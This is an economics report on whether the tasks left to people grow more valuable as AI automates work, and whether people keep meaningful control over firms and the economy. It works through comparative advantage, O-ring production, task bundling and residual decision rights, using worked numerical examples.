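# Human Comparative Advantage and Human Control as AI Takes Over More Tasks

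## What the question asks: tasks, income and control

Economists who study automation describe work as a collection of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. As artificial intelligence (AI) improves, machines take over more of these tasks. In many economic models of this process, people keep a small set of tasks that AI does relatively worst, and in some models those tasks become very valuable. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether people who keep those tasks can also control what firms and the wider economy do.

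The human share and human control could vary independently. Suppose a company needs 100 hours of human work a day and AI takes over 99 of them. If nothing ships without the last hour, the whole day's output now depends on it, whereas each hour used to account for a hundredth of the output. The *leverage* of human work, meaning the amount of total output that depends on one hour of it, has gone up a hundredfold. That leverage is the same whether the person who works the hour chooses what the company makes or only signs legally required forms about choices that software made the day before.

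### Tasks, jobs and who does what

A *task* is a unit of work that a manager could assign to a person or a machine, such as reading a chest X-ray or carrying a parcel upstairs. A *job* is a bundle of tasks. AI usually takes tasks out of the bundle one or a few at a time, and firms then rearrange what remains. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a 2026 essay that opens with the remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that people will do the 10 percent of a job left after AI automates 90, warns against treating a job as a checklist. A hospital that hands image-reading to AI can combine the radiologist's other work with supervision of the model, or split the two between a clinician and a technical specialist. Travel agents went through something similar. According to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the agents who stayed in the trade moved upmarket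 and charged for planning, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. (That average leaves out everyone who quit.)

Firms assign tasks largely by cost. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) writes the rule in a form that counts the human time AI still needs. A person does a task in one hour at wage *w*. The AI method uses computing power ("compute") that costs *c*, plus *v* hours of human review and correction. The firm gives the task to AI when

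c + wv ≤ w, or equivalently c ≤ (1 − v)w.

If the wage is $40 an hour and review takes six minutes (v = 0.1), AI gets the task when the compute costs $36 or less. People do more of the tasks when compute prices rise and fewer when AI becomes more efficient.

The same accounting shows that the share of tasks people keep can understate the share of hours they still work. Suppose each task used to take a person an hour. If AI takes over 90 percent of the tasks and a person spends six minutes reviewing each one, people work 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19 hours for every hour they used to work. They keep a tenth of the tasks but work almost a fifth of the hours, and nearly half of that time goes to checking what the AI did. The time spent checking does not show whether it gives people any control over the result.

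### Comparative advantage, with numbers

The standard explanation for why anyone would hire a person for a task that AI does better is *comparative advantage*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output than another producer would to do the same amount of it. Even someone who is worse at every task has a comparative advantage in at least one.

The figures in this two-task example show how much value one unit of computing time, or one hour of a person's time, produces in each task.

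| | Medical appointment | Electrical engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI, one unit of computing time | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Person, one hour | $200 | $50 |

The figures in the table come from a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, except the $50 for the person's hour of engineering, which this report adds to complete the table. The AI is five times as good as the person at medicine and forty times as good at engineering. With one unit of computing time and one human hour available, they produce $2,200 if the AI does engineering and the person does medicine, and $1,050 if they swap. The person does the medicine because each $1 of it means giving up only 25 cents of engineering, compared with $2 for the AI.

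A clinic could replace an hour of the doctor's work with a fifth of a unit of computing time. But engineering firms would pay $400 for that computing time, and the doctor produces only $200 in an hour. So she keeps the work at any hourly wage between the $50 she could earn as an engineer and the $200 she produces.

All of this depends on compute being scarce. If compute were so abundant that another unit cost only $100, the fifth of a unit would cost $20, and no clinic would pay the doctor more than that. Zhu (2026) derives a general form of this ceiling and calls it the compute-anchored wage. Where people and AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools, with limited supervision) can substitute for each other, the cost of compute caps human pay. Noahpinion argues, however, that abundant AI makes society richer, and richer people want more of what AI does best, so the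 price of using AI for anything else keeps rising. This argument holds if demand for the best uses grows as fast as the supply of compute. That may happen, but comparative advantage alone gives no reason to expect it.

Strictly speaking, compute doesn't have to be in fixed supply, so long as it has a price. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, let firms rent as many machines as they like at a fixed rate, and people can still find work when the machines are better at every task. In the simplest version of their model, people drop out when

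(human productivity ÷ machine productivity, at the person's best task) ≤ (the person's outside option ÷ the machine's rental rate).

The outside option is what a person would have without the job. If machines are twice as productive at everything, the left side is one half, and people work only while their outside option is worth less than half a machine's rental rate. Imas and colleagues then add skill at coordinating with coworkers, which matters more in larger firms. In one of their simulations, the outside option is 0.6 of the rental rate. Under the simple rule that is too high for people to keep working, but they keep their jobs because they coordinate better than the AI does. Their pay premium shrinks as the AI improves, and they drop out a little before it has caught up. In this condition, coordination skill contributes to output, as coding skill does, and gives people no managerial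 authority.

#### A job is not yet a living

The example also needs a wage that people can live on, which the principle does not guarantee. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that specialising and trading leaves both parties better off than if they did not trade, but the human wage could still be too low to buy food. In a world of human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because the workforce would shrink. Once AI can substitute for people in all work, that floor drops to the cost of running the AI. Barnett expects land and energy to be the limiting resources in the end, since investment cannot make more land. He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years. This guess covers only wages, and people might live well on dividends or state benefits.

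Noahpinion is the more hopeful of the two but accepts much of the same logic. The doctor stays employed because compute limits AI and not people. Energy, however, limits both, and if the owners of AI bid up its price far enough, people could end up like horses after the car arrived, when the city land under the stables had become worth more for other uses. So a good part of the disagreement is about which resource runs short and whether governments would step in. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses the horses to argue more bluntly that no economic law ensures there are as many jobs as people who want them.

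The table treats medicine and engineering as separate, but most production runs in sequences of steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that the cheapest arrangement can give AI a step at which people hold the comparative advantage, however wide, if the steps before and after it suit AI well enough. Making the AI more reliable at any of these three steps never returns the middle step to people.

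#### Who gives the orders

The table doesn't show who decides that the doctor sees patients. In two of the usual illustrations of comparative advantage, the party who is better at everything is also in charge. In Noahpinion's example, a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because his hours are worth more spent on deals. In Econlib's, a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire works twice as fast as his apprentice but leaves the apprentice to wind bobbins. Comparative advantage explains why the apprentice has a job, but the master and the merchant decide what cloth to weave.

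If AI replaces the master in the example, the comparative advantage argument secures the apprentice's place for people. They may well keep the master's place too, because they own the loom, because the law puts them there, or because they know something the AI doesn't. But each of those is a separate argument, and none depends on opportunity cost.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Claims about people "keeping a role" can refer to any of four things:

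- *Human task share* is the fraction of the tasks in a job, firm or economy that people still perform.
- *Labour share* is the fraction of total income paid for human work. In the United States it was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the lowest in a series that starts in 1947. The index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell by another 0.7 percent in the third quarter. Neither number isolates the effect of AI.
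- *Formal authority* is the recognised right to decide.
- *Real authority* is actual influence over what the decision turns out to be, and it depends on knowledge as well as rights. The distinction comes from Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, who built a model of how the two separate.

The chief executive of a parcel company performs a tiny fraction of its tasks but decides which cities it serves. A courier does the deliveries the company depends on, but may decide little more than which door to knock on first. The labour share includes both salaries, so it doesn't distinguish between their levels of control. Leverage doesn't fully distinguish between them either. The company would stop if all its couriers stopped, but if one stops, it sends another, so an individual courier gets little say from this dependence unless the couriers act together.

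The chief executive's control is also less secure than it looks. She has formal authority over routes, prices and staffing. But if she receives finished plans from people or software with far more information than she has time to learn, she may have little influence on those plans, even though she signs them. This problem doesn't require AI. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

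The four quantities can also move in opposite directions. A law requiring a well-paid person to sign every loan would raise the human task share and the labour share, but might not change who or what decides which loans to approve. Or people could do almost no paid work, live on dividends, and still tell the machines what to make. Evidence about jobs and wages therefore supports conclusions about control only when combined with separate evidence that links the two.

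### What counts as control, and whose it is

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted people to remain responsible for the use of lethal force. It has since spread well beyond weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person can be present with too little information or too few options to affect anything that matters. They propose two necessary conditions. A system must *track* the relevant human reasons and facts, so that its behaviour would change if those changed. It must also be possible to *trace* an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the purpose as avoiding situations in which nobody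 is responsible.

In an economy, who directs the work matters as much as who is to blame for it, so a more practical definition helps. People have *meaningful control* over some work when they can set its aims, notice when it departs from them, and effectively refuse or reverse it. All three parts are necessary. A clerk who checks loans against a policy may catch every error and reject every bad file, but still lacks meaningful control over the lending because somebody else chose the policy.

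Noticing a problem is hard because work can look right for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was very good at telling wolves from huskies but turned out to rely on snow in the background. Anyone who judged it by its results on similar photographs would have approved it.

The words "with effect" also matter. A manager may have the right to reject an AI system's plan, but that right gives little control if the only alternative is the same system's next plan, or a month of manual work that nobody on staff remembers how to do.

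That leaves the matter of who holds the control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may be under meaningful human control even when it does not follow its operator's wishes, so long as it answers to the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or other people along the chain. They also allow that it may be under control and pursuing bad ends. Both points matter more in an economy than in a weapon, because the people involved want different things. At least three levels need separating:

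- One worker, who can decline a task or halt a process.
- A firm's owners, who can replace the managers, change the product or close the business.
- People at large, who act through votes, laws and courts, and through what they agree to buy and to work on.

Control at one level can grow while it shrinks at another. If the parcel company ended up with a single owner, no employees and a thousand AI agents that did as the owner asked, the owner would be firmly in control, but the couriers would have lost whatever say they had. The public would keep as much say as the law gave it and the authorities could enforce. It would be accurate to report that "humans remain in control" of the company, but that would leave out most of what had changed.

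### Four positions

The debate has four main positions, which overlap in places.

- The last human tasks gain in value: as AI makes everything around them cheap, the tasks left to people become bottlenecks, meaning that their speed or quality limits the whole output, and the people who do them earn more and count for more.
- People keep the deciding roles: AI takes over the execution, while judgement, responsibility and the choice of aims stay with human beings.
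- AI takes the last tasks too: the human remainder is a stage on the way to full automation, and the work of deciding goes with the rest.
- Influence drains away gradually: through many small replacements of people by AI, and without any takeover, human beings lose their hold on firms, markets and governments, possibly while many of them still have jobs, a process its proponents call gradual disempowerment.

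## The case that the last human tasks gain in value

Dario Amodei said at a press briefing in Manhattan on 5 May 2026 that the last 10 percent of a job "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this with his 2025 statements that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office work within years. Amodei qualified the new remark almost immediately, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under that much strain may behave in odd ways.

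In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had told a similar story about farming. When threshing machines and seed drills took over parts of the work, the parts left to farmers became "more and more leveraged", and farmers' wages kept rising. But in the same essay he bets "pretty strongly" against AI following that course all the way.

Gans started from the May remark and asked when it would be true. If a lawyer no longer has to review routine documents, she may spend the time working out what the client wants and testing a strategy, so that the service gets better and cheaper and more people buy it. Or there may be less legal work to do, and the firm may need fewer lawyers. Which of these happens depends on how the remaining tasks relate to the automated ones, so it can't be settled by counting the automated tasks.

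### One bad part spoils the product

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and the failure of one kind, the O-rings that sealed its booster rockets, destroyed it in 1986. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production that works the same way. Each of *n* tasks has a quality *q*, defined as the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, once a given worker has done the task. A *q* of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins the product 5 times in 100 and is otherwise perfect, or someone who always takes 5 percent off its value. The qualities multiply:

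expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

Here *k* is capital, α measures how much capital contributes, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task is done perfectly. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

A made-up example shows what this implies for automation. It ignores capital and scale, and values a perfect product at 1. If ten people each do one task at a quality of 0.95, output is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. An extra unit of quality in any one task is worth the other nine qualities multiplied together, which is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. If machines then do nine of the tasks at 0.99 and a person still does the tenth at 0.95, output rises to about 0.87, and an extra unit of quality in the human task is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. The person's skill hasn't changed, but quality in her task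 is worth about 45% more because less goes wrong in the other tasks.

Kremer's paper does not cover machines, and the 0.99 is an assumption. If the machines reached only 0.90, a unit of quality in the last task would be worth 0.39, well below its starting value. Whether the last task gains or loses value therefore depends on whether the machines do better or worse than the people they replaced.

Kremer used the same multiplication to explain why good workers end up at the same firms. A firm with excellent people in its first *n* − 1 tasks gains most from an excellent person in the last one, so it outbids other firms for that person. He thought this might be one reason secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks. The same argument applies if good machines replace the good colleagues, so the firms with the best AI should bid the most for the person who does what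 the AI can't.

### More time for fewer tasks

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add machines to this kind of production and give the worker a fixed amount of time. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the newsletter of the economist Alex Imas, sets out the algebra. A worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks. The quality of a task done by hand is *a* times the hours spent on it, where *a* is the worker's productivity. For a fixed rent per task, the firm can instead install a machine that delivers quality θ and takes none of the worker's time. If the firm automates *k* tasks, output goes from

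(ah/n)ⁿ to θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

In the second expression, machine quality replaces human quality in *k* tasks, and the worker gives each remaining task more time. Gans and Goldfarb call the second change the focus mechanism.

The table below applies the formula to a worker with ten tasks, ten hours and *a* = 1. Each machine does its task exactly as well as the worker did before any automation (θ = 1). The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

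| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 39.1 |
| 7 | 3.33 | 37.0 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | none left | 1 |

Output can rise even when the machines are worse than the worker was. If one of a worker's ten tasks is automated, a machine 39 percent as good as the worker would leave output unchanged, because the worker can use the freed time to do the other nine tasks better. If nine tasks are automated at once, the machines would have to be 77 percent as good to keep output unchanged.

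The table also shows why firms may adopt automation in bundles. Suppose a machine rents for the value of two units of output. The first machine adds 1.6 units, so it loses money. Two machines together add 5.0 units and cost 4. A manager who tries one tool at a time would reject the first and never learn that the pair is profitable. Machines could improve smoothly for years while the firm does nothing, and then it might install several at once. Two other models produce similar jumps for different reasons. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, the jumps come from running adjacent AI steps together. In *Workflows and Automation*, they come from learning. Workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do because the practice makes them better at the tasks it can't, so the first few tools add little or nothing.

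A firm that looked only at output would stop automating after six tasks in this example. The worker now has two and a half hours for each of the other four and does them two and a half times as well as a machine would. As machines improve, the firm automates more of these tasks, and once machines are more than two and a half times as good as the worker originally was, only one task stays human. But to beat her at that last task, a machine would have to be ten times as good as she was at the start, because she now spends the entire day on it. If the model were right about this, people could hold on to a single, very valuable task for a long time.

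The weak point is the assumption that quality keeps growing in proportion to time. Spending ten times as long on a legal brief doesn't make it ten times as good. In Kremer's version quality can't go above 1, so a worker already at 0.95 gains at most about 5 percent by concentrating on fewer tasks. Talent is also often harder to move between tasks than hours are. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a podcast episode on Kremer's paper, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of basketball in which height stops mattering, and Benzell objects that a tall player couldn't convert his height into agility.

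#### What happens to pay

The third result in Gans and Goldfarb is that labour income can rise under partial automation, because each task the machines do well multiplies the value of the worker's task. With nine tasks automated in the table, output is 10 if a person does the last task and 1 if a machine does it. The firm would therefore pay a person up to nine units of output, plus the rent it saves on the tenth machine. Competition among people who could do the task may keep the actual wage far below that.

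The size of the gap depends on how bad the alternative is, and the alternative improves. In the earlier example, nine machines at 0.99 and a person at 0.95 make a product worth 0.87. When nothing else can do her task, the firm would lose the whole 0.87 if she left. Once a machine can do it at 0.90, the firm would lose only 0.91 × (0.95 − 0.90), or about 0.05, plus the machine's rent, so that is the most it will pay to keep her.

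Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu show in *Robots or Workers* that being able to automate gives firms an outside option in wage negotiations, which raises their bargaining power even if they never install the machine. For this reason, Gans calls the effect on wages "less predictable" once full automation becomes credible, since the worker's contribution may grow while the firm's need for her shrinks. High pay for the last task also gives the firm a reason to automate it.

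### From one worker to everyone

Output per worker alone is a poor guide to the number of workers. The essay on Imas's newsletter gives the example of a firm with ten employees who each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten and customers still want ten in total, nine people lose their jobs. If the lower price brings in enough new customers, the firm hires more workers.

Whether a firm needs more or less labour as productivity rises depends on the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose labour is the only cost, productivity rises tenfold and the price falls to a tenth. With a constant elasticity of 1.5, sales rise about 32-fold and the firm needs about three times as many hours as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales roughly triple and two thirds of the hours disappear. Amodei's claim that the last 10 percent expands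 to fill the day therefore holds only if demand grows tenfold, either for the same product or for something else the same people can make. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) reports that Jack Dorsey, co-founder of the payments company Block, announced a cut from 10,000 staff to fewer than 6,000 in February 2026 because AI tools meant the company needed fewer people.

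For the economy as a whole, the usual starting point is the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They separate three effects:

- The displacement effect: machines take over tasks that people used to do, which lowers the demand for labour and its share of income.
- The productivity effect: production gets cheaper, people and firms spend what they save, and some of that spending pays for human work.
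- The reinstatement effect: new tasks appear in which people have the comparative advantage.

*Automation* (Restrepo 2023) reviews the evidence on how the first two effects offset each other. Which is larger depends heavily on how much better the machine is than the worker. If a task costs a firm $100 in wages, a machine that does it for $95 displaces $100 of labour and frees $5 to spend elsewhere. A machine that does it for $5 displaces the same $100 but frees $95. Economists call the $95 kind "so-so" automation, and it is the kind workers should most want to avoid. AI Frontiers concludes that workers stand to gain from automation only when the machines are far better than they are.

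Total pay is the labour share multiplied by total income. If automation cuts the labour share from 60 percent to 30 percent, workers as a group earn more only if total income more than doubles. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* and added that labour's share is unlikely to collapse. That goes further than the abstract, in which Gans and Goldfarb find that labour *income* can rise. If labour income triples while the economy grows tenfold, labour's share falls by 70 percent.

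#### Which task goes

The models above treat tasks as more or less interchangeable. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that the effects of automation on pay and employment depend on whether it removes the expert part of an occupation or the easy part. When it removes the easy part, fewer people can do the remaining work, so pay rises and employment may fall. Removing the expert part opens the occupation to almost anyone, so employment rises and pay may fall.

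Two American occupations fit the pattern. Navigation software replaced taxi drivers' and chauffeurs' knowledge of the streets. Between 1980 and 2018, their employment rose by 249 percent, compared with 49 percent in other occupations, while their hourly wages grew by 16 percent, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. Spell-checkers took over the dull part of proofreading, and over the same period proofreaders' employment fell by 60 percent while their wages grew by 44 percent. Ride-hailing apps and the decline of newspapers must account for some of these changes, so the figures are more an illustration of the theory than a test of it. They do undermine the idea that the tasks AI leaves to humans must be the valuable ones.

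#### Weak links in a whole economy

In *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, Charles Jones uses an economy-wide counterpart of the O-ring argument to help explain why income per person in the richest countries is more than 50 times that in the poorest. Firms buy inputs from other firms, so a problem at one firm can reduce output at every firm further down the chain. Unreliable electricity, for example, can make a clothing factory unproductive even if its machines are good.

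If human tasks are the weak links in an otherwise automated economy, they limit its growth, and spending shifts towards them. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation, includes this effect. As AI takes over tasks, people move into the shrinking set it can't yet do, and how much those tasks limit output depends on how easily other tasks can substitute for them. In the model, workers can switch tasks instantly. Retraining takes time in practice, so the actual bottlenecks could be tighter for a while, and many people could be out of work even as the remaining human tasks become more valuable.

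Benzell and Fradkin doubt that weak links matter as much for an economy as for one worker. Asked how far production follows O-ring logic, they guess 80 percent for an individual and 20 to 30 percent for the whole economy. A large economy has more ways around a problem, and more emerge over time. When Challenger flew, the shuttle's O-rings were a weak link in getting American astronauts to orbit. Now there are several kinds of rocket, each with different weak links. Similarly, if a human bottleneck were expensive, buyers would look for products that don't need it.

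### Leverage and attention

Amodei also cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If engineers speed up one part of a process, the parts they haven't touched limit the overall gain. Applied to work, it gives the arithmetic behind his remark. Suppose machines do a fraction *s* of the work and take up practically none of anyone's time. People still do the other 1 − *s*, so a product that used to need one human hour now needs 1 − *s* hours, and output per human hour rises by a factor of

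1/(1 − s).

Human leverage is tenfold when AI does 90 percent of the work and a hundredfold when it does 99 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent therefore adds far more leverage than going from zero to 90.

Human attention per unit of output falls by the same factor, since one figure is the reciprocal of the other. A loan officer who used to spend an hour on each application has six minutes for each at 90 percent automation and 36 seconds at 99 percent. Over an eight-hour day, the number of applications that depend on her rises from 8 to 80 to 800.

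These figures assume that nobody checks the machines' work. If each automated hour still needs *v* hours of review, the factor becomes 1/((1 − s) + sv). The last column of the table uses the six minutes of review (*v* = 0.1) from the example in the previous section.

| Share of work automated | Output per human hour, no review | Human time per unit, no review | Output per human hour, with review |
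|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 hour | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 30 minutes | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 6 minutes | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 36 seconds | 9.2 |

If people spend six minutes reviewing each hour of automated work, output per human hour can't exceed 10 times its level without automation. To reach even 50 times that level at 99 percent automation, people would have to cut review to about 36 seconds per automated hour. More checking therefore means less output per human hour, so a firm that competes on output per employee has a reason to give up checking.

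Coey (2026) shows how the pressure to cut the remaining human time grows as AI takes over other tasks. Suppose a programmer spends half her time writing code and half getting colleagues to agree. Halving the time spent on agreement raises output by a third. If AI first cuts the coding time to zero, the same change doubles output. Meetings that were once a minor nuisance become the firm's largest expense. The same pressure applies to review.

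Less attention per unit does not always mean less control, though. A person can spend a morning setting a lending policy that affects a million loans, and the time per loan hardly matters. But noticing which of those loans went wrong takes time that grows with the number of loans, or a sampling method good enough to replace that time. It is therefore much easier for one person to set the aims for a large amount of work than to notice when the work departs from them.

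### From income to control

These models yield results about wages, employment and output, but in each one, someone other than the person with the valuable task makes the decisions. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the firm chooses what to automate, and the worker chooses only how to divide her hours. In Kremer's, firms choose capital and staff to maximise profit. In *GATE*, an imaginary social planner assigns everyone to tasks. So even if the last human tasks are valuable, it follows that people steer the economy only if several further premises are true.

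The formulas apply to any task that production can't do without. Coey is optimistic about which tasks these will be, and identifies the bottlenecks as the taste to know what to produce and the credibility to get an organisation to agree on it. People who did that work would have much of the control over what organisations produce. *What Will Remain for People to Do* gives three reasons for tasks to stay human, and only one suggests that people would keep this kind of control. Some tasks have a moral character, and people may insist that a human being exercise the judgement. Other tasks stay human because customers like a human touch, or because of comparative advantage, and these need not give people any control over the wider economy. A fully booked massage therapist, for example, makes decisions only about her own business.

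Another premise is that people can turn the importance of their work into a say over it. Challenger's flight depended on the work of its booster engineers. The night before the launch, they warned that the O-rings might not seal in the cold, and managers overruled them. To prevent the launch, the engineers would have needed the authority to stop it or enough combined bargaining power that nobody could proceed without them. Employees usually agree to follow instructions, within limits, in return for pay, so becoming more valuable may raise their salary without giving them more say over the work.

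The link is more plausible for a whole population. Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy being unable to operate without its people. This could hold even if no individual worker had any influence, but only if a large part of the population still does work the economy needs and can act together. A few thousand very well-paid specialists would fit the O-ring model without improving everyone else's bargaining position.

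People would also need the time and knowledge to tell when something is wrong, and their refusal would have to cost the firm enough to matter. The second condition can fail while they still have their jobs. In the earlier example, the worker at 0.95 is better than the machine at 0.90, and the firm may well keep her if her wage is low enough. Before the machine existed, her refusal stopped production. Now the machine can take over, so her refusal costs the firm about a twentieth of the product's value plus the machine's rent, and the firm can ignore her if she objects to what it is making.

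## The case that people keep the deciding roles

Challenger's launch depended on the work of its booster engineers, but they couldn't stop the launch because their managers had the power to decide. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, thinks this power is the part of work people are most likely to keep. Someone has to settle the matters that no contract or procedure covers, and he argues that others will accept the decision only from a person who can suffer for getting it wrong. He and the economists Jin Li and Yanhui Wu begin by asking why a job survives when AI can do some of its tasks.

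### Weak and strong bundles

Employers pay for whole jobs rather than single tasks, so AI's effect on a job depends both on whether it can do a task and on how much it costs to separate that task from the rest. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can help a person with one of them, or do it alone while the person does the other. If separating the tasks is cheap, the bundle is *weak*. AI does one task, the person's job narrows to the other, and workers lose out unless lower prices bring in many more sales. If separating them is expensive, the bundle is *strong*, and the person keeps the whole job and does it better with AI's help.

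A made-up customer-service call gives a rough idea of how handover costs decide whether a firm splits a job between AI and an employee or leaves the whole job to an employee who uses AI. The routine half of the call takes $10 of the employee's time and the delicate half takes another $10. With AI helping her, the routine half takes only $6 of her time, so the call costs $16. If AI handles the routine half alone for $1, the call costs $11 plus the cost of handing the customer over. The firm therefore splits the job only if a handover costs less than $5. Cheaper AI would hardly change this, because even free AI would raise that limit only to $6. A better AI assistant would make a split less likely. If the routine half took only $2 of her time, a handover would have to cost less than $1.

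Garicano accepts this implication. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a talk in which he called unbundling, rather than automation, the real threat to workers. He argued that if coordination gets easier, AI will do more of the tasks and leave workers with little of the original job. More people can do the work that remains, so pay for it collapses.

#### Travel agents and accountants

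Garicano's essay in Silicon Continent applies the distinction to travel agents. Searching for flights and issuing tickets was a weak bundle, and travel agents' employment is now more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. He takes the higher relative pay of those who stayed as a sign that they kept the strong part of the job.

A reader's comment on Silicon Continent suggests that agents' average relative pay may instead have risen because the worst-paid agents left. For example, suppose six of every ten agents earned 79 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 and the other four earned 99 percent. Their average would be 87 percent, the actual figure for that year. If the six then quit, the average would rise to 99 percent, the actual figure for 2025, without any relative gain for the four who stayed. The fall in employment is good evidence of a weak bundle, but the pay figures don't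 show that the remaining bundle is strong.

His other example compares accountants with bookkeeping clerks. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94 percent. The United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, with median pay of $81,680. Official projections show their number growing by 5 percent through 2034, while the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks falls by 6 percent. Garicano argues that clerks record transactions, which software can do separately, while an accountant applies tax law to a particular client, signs the audit and carries the legal risk. But for most of the years since 2013, no software could have done an accountant's whole job, so the occupation's survival doesn't show that these tasks would stay bundled in a human job if software could do them all.

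#### What makes a bundle strong

Garicano names unpredictable demand as one of three things that hold tasks together. A customer who calls about a small bug may turn out to have a serious problem with the account, so the firm can't sort the calls in advance. Wu spent time at a customer-service company in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years but still needed human agents to recognise what customers weren't saying and to avoid exchanges that could end up on social media. A senior manager there said that separating those tasks from the routine ones would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", which would cost too much.

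Tasks also stay together when doing one makes a person better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image.

The third is that nobody can measure the AI's and the person's contributions separately. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz identified this problem in teams of people. If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and the result is a disaster, it may be impossible to tell whose part went wrong. Garicano expects banks, regulators and clients to want one person who is responsible for all of it.

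Unpredictable demand and spillovers can protect a job without giving its holder any control. The agent in Hangzhou may be very good at calming customers but needn't have any say over the refund policy that made them angry. AI can also reduce the skill a job requires without splitting the job up. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, when AI runs several steps in a row, the worker needs only the skill to check the last one. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that bundling can preserve a top job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. If people learned to do the top job by doing the lower one, the firm will eventually have trouble filling the top job. Garicano concedes that the disruption of junior careers is real.

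### Deciding what no contract covers

Garicano thinks his case is stronger than bundling alone suggests. A firm is a coalition of people who want different things. The marketing department wants more advertising, the engineers want more AI, and someone has to decide who loses. Contracts can't settle every conflict in advance. A construction contract may set a March deadline without specifying whether the electrician or the plumber goes first when both need the same wall on the same day. The manager decides, using *residual decision rights*, the right to decide whatever contracts and rules leave open. The term comes from the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, who tie such rights to ownership.

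An AI system might know the best order in which to do the wall. But Garicano regards these rights as institutional, so knowing the answer isn't enough to hold them. He thinks the holder needs three things:

- Knowledge that people share only with someone they trust. The plumber may not admit how much slack he has in his schedule, because the slack is his bargaining power.
- Something to lose. When a product launch fails at Sonos, the audio company, the chief executive is fired and the company moves on. An AI agent can't be sued, and replacing it doesn't signal a fresh start in the same way.
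- Legitimacy. People put up with decisions they dislike if the process looks fair and the decider answers for the result. Garicano thinks this is why organisations hold so many meetings.

Trust matters most once one side has committed itself. xAI could have chosen another city before it built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but once it had spent billions on the site, the city was able to demand concessions, and it did so. People enter such relationships more readily with someone whose reputation will suffer for taking advantage of them.

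Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, makes a related argument about employees, who take direction for a wage because nobody can specify all their work beforehand. Even a superhuman AI couldn't write a contract that replaced this arrangement, because it wouldn't know how hard the worker intends to try, and she wouldn't know whether the firm will keep its promises. This is a good reason to expect employment to last, but a much weaker reason to expect people to keep control. The worker in Serôdio's account gives up her say in decisions in exchange for the wage, and the argument doesn't depend on a human directing her.

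How income is divided could depend on whether production needs a person. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers an economy with more computing power than problems to use it on. If AI can work without any human act, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the opportunities to use AI. If each unit of output needs a human act, everyone works and all the income goes to labour. But the act can be a judgement, an acceptance of liability or a physical movement, such as carrying a box to the door, so people can meet this condition without holding the deciding roles.

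#### Institutions can change

Another comment on Silicon Continent objects that these arguments work only against "a frozen version of the technology". A bundle is strong only while it is hard to split, and an AI system that remembers each customer, handles surprises and negotiates in real time would make it easy to split. Authority rests on registries, licences and liability rules, which governments can change.

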